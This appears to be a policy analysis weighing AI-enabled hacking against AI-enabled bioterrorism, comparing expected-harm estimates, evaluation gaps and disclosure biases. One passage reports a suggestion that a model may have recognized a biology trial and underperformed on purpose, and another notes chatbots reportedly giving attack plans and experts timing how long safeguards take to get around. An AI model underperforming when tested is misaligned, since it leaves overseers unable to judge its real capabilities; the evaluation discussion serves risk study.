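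Terrorism researchers support another part of the case, the doubt about the worst scenarios. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* argues that many feared uses of AI are still hypothetical, and that terrorists have generally preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* also expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional threats about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

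None of these three argues that hacking should outrank biology. Their reasoning supports giving a higher rank to whatever attackers already do, which includes hacking but also bombs and propaganda. This reasoning is also a weaker guide to future attacks than to past ones. Terrorists may have avoided biological weapons because they were difficult and unreliable, and the same practical preferences could lead terrorists to use them if AI made them easier. Knowing what most terrorists prefer also offers little reassurance, because a single exception could start a pandemic.

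### The case for keeping biology first

The argument for biology depends mostly on severity. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that an epidemic started by one person or a very small group might kill about 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. With deaths on that scale, even a small probability produces a large expected harm. By comparison, most hacked companies are running again within weeks.

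Some researchers also think the probability is rising. Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What’s the Real Risk?*, quotes RAND president Jason Matheny and his co-authors, who wrote that the barriers to biological attacks "are falling apart". Two of those co-authors, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, reported in 2025 that current models could guide users through demanding virology work, which challenges the idea that the need for practical skill protects the public. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) predicts that AI will meaningfully increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism.

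RAND's own 2024 study, however, found that AI gave no significant help with planning a biological attack. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* attributes the disagreement to different methods and outcomes. That is probably right, but it means neither result can substitute for the other.

One argument is that a biological attack must succeed at several stages, and AI helps most with those that depend on information. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of making a sound plan, a 1% chance of then succeeding in the laboratory and a 10% chance of completing the remaining stages. The overall chance is 0.05%. An AI that made every plan perfect would only double this, while one that raised the laboratory figure from 1% to 5% would multiply it by five. Anterola and colleagues reason this way but warn against relying on it. Some stages can succeed by more than one route, so simply multiplying the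 chances underestimates the danger, and new design tools and laboratory automation are already weakening the practical barriers.

The main problem with ranking risks by severity is that someone can put any danger first by imagining a large enough catastrophe, as long as nobody can show that its probability is close to zero. Focusing on one serious danger can also leave people less prepared for another. According to CTC Sentinel, American officials before September 11, 2001 were so preoccupied with states such as Iraq that they discounted al-Qaeda.

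### The case against a single ranking

Some people would rather not rank cyber and biological risks together at all, and Anterola and colleagues come close to this position. They can tie the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage to real observations for hacking but not for biology, and they call this a difference "of kind, not degree". The Federation of American Scientists has another reason for caution, which is that AI risk comes from the way capable tools interact with the institutions and infrastructure around them, rather than belonging to any single field.

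Joint categories can also misdescribe the dangers they combine. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full report of the 272-expert survey covered by Axios, describes AI with dangerous capabilities, including hacking and biological engineering, as a low-probability, high-impact risk. That description fits an engineered pandemic quite well but everyday hacking very poorly.

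People rank the dangers whenever they divide resources between them. A testing institute with ten new positions has to decide how many go to biologists, and refusing to compare the dangers only hides the judgment behind that decision. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. Critics can examine a published estimate and dispute its assumptions, which is much harder to do with an unstated preference.

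Both sides have a point, and they are partly talking about different documents. A budget has to rank the two dangers, but a scientific survey can describe them separately without ranking them.

### Two estimates on a common scale

Anterola and colleagues tried to put the companies' thresholds on one scale by translating them into expected harm. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year in harm from hacking. They gave no figure for biology because they had nothing to check one against.

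The researchers acknowledge that almost every detailed number behind the $67.9 billion is their own judgment. They started from the $500 billion estimate and chose figures for each type of attack that added up to it. That total counts spending on defense as harm, so it rises when a company buys better security software. They also assumed that defenders get no help from AI, which is clearly too pessimistic.

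About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing, email fraud against businesses and common malware. Some of this is more fraud than hacking. If AI-assisted defense canceled all the harm in these three categories, $18.25 billion would remain. The researchers' firmest conclusion is therefore only that unrestricted public access to such a model would probably add more than $1 billion of expected harm a year. To bring the harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access would give them. Nobody has shown that any existing safeguards achieve this.

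Righetti estimated the risk from biology, but only for attacks by individuals or very small groups. The model estimates how many people have the relevant training, how many of them could make a virus, escape detection and try in a given year, how often an attempt would start an epidemic, and how many people would die. In the scenario, an AI system enables an extra 10% of science graduates to produce a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. Without further protective measures, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion.

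Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their middle estimate rose from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths a year. At the same value per life, that is about $50 billion of added harm.

| Estimate | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Hacking, main estimate | $67.9 billion |
| Hacking, if AI-assisted defense cancels half of the simpler attacks | $43.1 billion |
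| Hacking, if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year and not $500 billion | About $14 billion |
| Hacking, if cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year | About $136 billion |
| Biology, Righetti | About $100 billion |
| Biology, Righetti's reviewers | About $50 billion |

The two main estimates put biology above hacking. Replacing the main biology estimate with the reviewers' figure reverses the order, and then allowing for some AI-assisted defense puts biology first again. All of these assumptions are defensible, so the figures don't determine the ranking.

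The comparison also mixes an existing model with a hypothetical one. Anterola and colleagues based their estimate on tests of Mythos Preview, while Righetti asked what would happen if a future system gave people a certain amount of help. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI did slightly worse than those without it. Based on a rough calculation from the trial's counts, a gain of more than about 7 percentage points on those tasks is unlikely. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably fell short of the 10-point gain in Righetti's scenario, though newer models might not.

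The weakest assumption in the biological model is how many people would attempt an attack. Righetti assumes well under one in a million capable people would do so each year, and there are very few historical cases to base this on. Twice as many attempts would mean roughly twice as many expected deaths. The range for the main scenario is correspondingly wide, from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year.

The 14,000 is a middle estimate, but a ranking by expected harm should use the average, which is higher because the range is so lopsided toward high values. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, a common choice for such ranges, the average would be four to six times the middle estimate. Biology would then rank well ahead of hacking in most rows of the table, but mainly because of possibilities that Righetti considers unlikely.

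*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* avoids false precision by using words instead of numbers. For instance, it rates AI-enabled coordination among attackers as having a "realistic possibility" of raising each of the three factors in expected harm. Such ratings reflect the uncertainty more accurately, but nobody can add them up or compare them with a dollar figure for hacking.

### How reporting distorts the comparison

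Researchers test what is easy to test, and practice networks let them watch a model attempt nearly a whole cyberattack. In biology, according to Anterola and colleagues, most tests cover planning and parts of the laboratory work, while the later stages, which could matter most, have no agreed tests. Results on hacking therefore look more complete, and writers can describe them more confidently, but this is weak evidence about which danger is greater.

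Newer models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In Anthropic's trials with experts, people with Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and people with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The difference may well be chance, but Anterola and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.6 could have recognized the trial and underperformed. If so, the tests could make biology look safer as models become more capable.

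Companies are also more likely to disclose hacking cases than biological ones, because publishing the details of a hacking case helps other defenders, while equivalent details about biology might help an attacker. Suppose a company finds 20 serious hacking cases and 4 biological ones, and publishes 10 of the hacking cases and 1 of the biological ones. Readers would think hacking cases were ten times as common, when the company had found only five times as many.

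Safeguards that work also remove the evidence that they were needed. A year without biological attacks could mean that filters stopped all ten people who would have used a chatbot to prepare one, or that nobody tried. A critic could therefore call effective filters a waste of money, or a company could claim credit for filters that stopped no one. Records of blocked requests help only a little to distinguish these cases, since most people who trigger a filter are probably students, scientists or simply curious. Testing models without their filters shows what help the filters block, but not how many people would misuse it.

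Most of these distortions tend to make hacking look more important relative to biology, especially because companies added strong biological safeguards first. But a frightening scenario can attract attention long before there is evidence for it, which can have the opposite effect. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) worry more about the scenarios nobody has thought of. They use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. They propose systematically writing and refining scenarios of possible catastrophes, then estimating how likely and how damaging each would be.

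A ranking of only hacking and biology can also leave out a third danger. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. She also describes a November 2026 audit in which the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for terrorist attacks, including mass-casualty bombings, from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Bombings belong to neither category, so this evidence would not move hacking or biology up or down the ranking, however serious it is.

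### The evidence dilemma

The best response to the evidence dilemma that Bengio described depends partly on the costs of acting too early or too late. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of the $10 trillion pandemic from the worked example. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the safeguard prevents $5 billion of expected harm a year, for a net gain of $4 billion. If the chance is only 0.005%, it prevents $250 million, for a net loss of $750 million. When it is unclear which figure is right, the safeguard is worth adopting if the higher one has at least about a 16% chance of being correct.

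Waiting three years would give up $12 billion if the higher figure is correct. Policymakers would also learn almost nothing from the wait, because three years without a pandemic are 99.7% likely on the higher figure and over 99.9% likely on the lower one. The fifth question the Federation of American Scientists recommends to policymakers is whether the evidence will arrive in time for them to change course, and whether anyone can speed it up. For biology, watching for attacks clearly wouldn't produce evidence in time, but better laboratory trials might.

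Waiting for more evidence is more useful in hacking than in biology because the evidence arrives quickly. OpenAI went from doubt to proof about Astra in less than a month. A short delay before a release can therefore resolve much of the uncertainty, if the company keeps the model secure in the meantime. This is a reason to act on weaker evidence in biology than in hacking, even if biology is not the larger danger.

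The dilemma is also less severe when a decision is easy to reverse. Anthropic could loosen its biology filters within months once it saw that they blocked too many harmless requests. But a company that publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run it, can't take them back. The case for caution is therefore stronger before an open release than before a release through a company's own servers, where it can change the safeguards later.

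### What could count as a test

Predictions about terrorism are often too vague to score. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Without a minimum size for an attack, readers could disagree about whether a minor poisoning counts.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack involving AI may occur. Its four authors include Juelich and the computer scientist Stephen Casper, who also helped write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, so the two publications are not entirely independent. In an interview for *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper defined a major event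 as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some AI laws use similar thresholds.

Casper expects the attack to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed model, one that a company runs on its own servers. The prediction would be wrong only if the attackers used a closed model with good safeguards, and after a disaster almost any safeguards will look poor. A fair test would require someone to grade the safeguards beforehand, for example by how many hours an expert needs to get around them. The UK AI Security Institute has already published such times for biological misuse.

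The predictions describe how an attack might happen, so they can't directly show which danger deserves more weight. Even the type of the first attack would be poor evidence for the ranking. In the worked example, the cyberattack has a 30% chance each year and the pandemic 0.1%, so the first major event would be a cyberattack more than 99% of the time, yet the pandemic has over three times the expected harm. People who rank biology as the greater risk should therefore expect a cyberattack to happen before a pandemic, and they wouldn't have to change their ranking if it did.

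Other observations would be more informative:

| Observation | What it would change | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| In a large laboratory trial, current models help at least 10 more novices in every 100 succeed | The number of people able to make a weapon | Biology up |
| A similar trial rules out even a small benefit for both novices and experts | The same number | Biology down |
| Successful break-ins rise well above their earlier trend, mostly where attackers used AI | The harm that AI adds through hacking | Hacking up |
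| Successful break-ins stay level while attackers' use of AI keeps growing | The same harm | Hacking down |
| The first major AI-enabled attack is a cyberattack | Very little, since both sides expect it | Almost none |

Researchers can make the two observations about break-ins if governments publish consistent counts. The laboratory trials would be much harder because they need many people and the law limits the work. Researchers could still learn something from a smaller trial if they stated beforehand which results would raise or lower their estimate.
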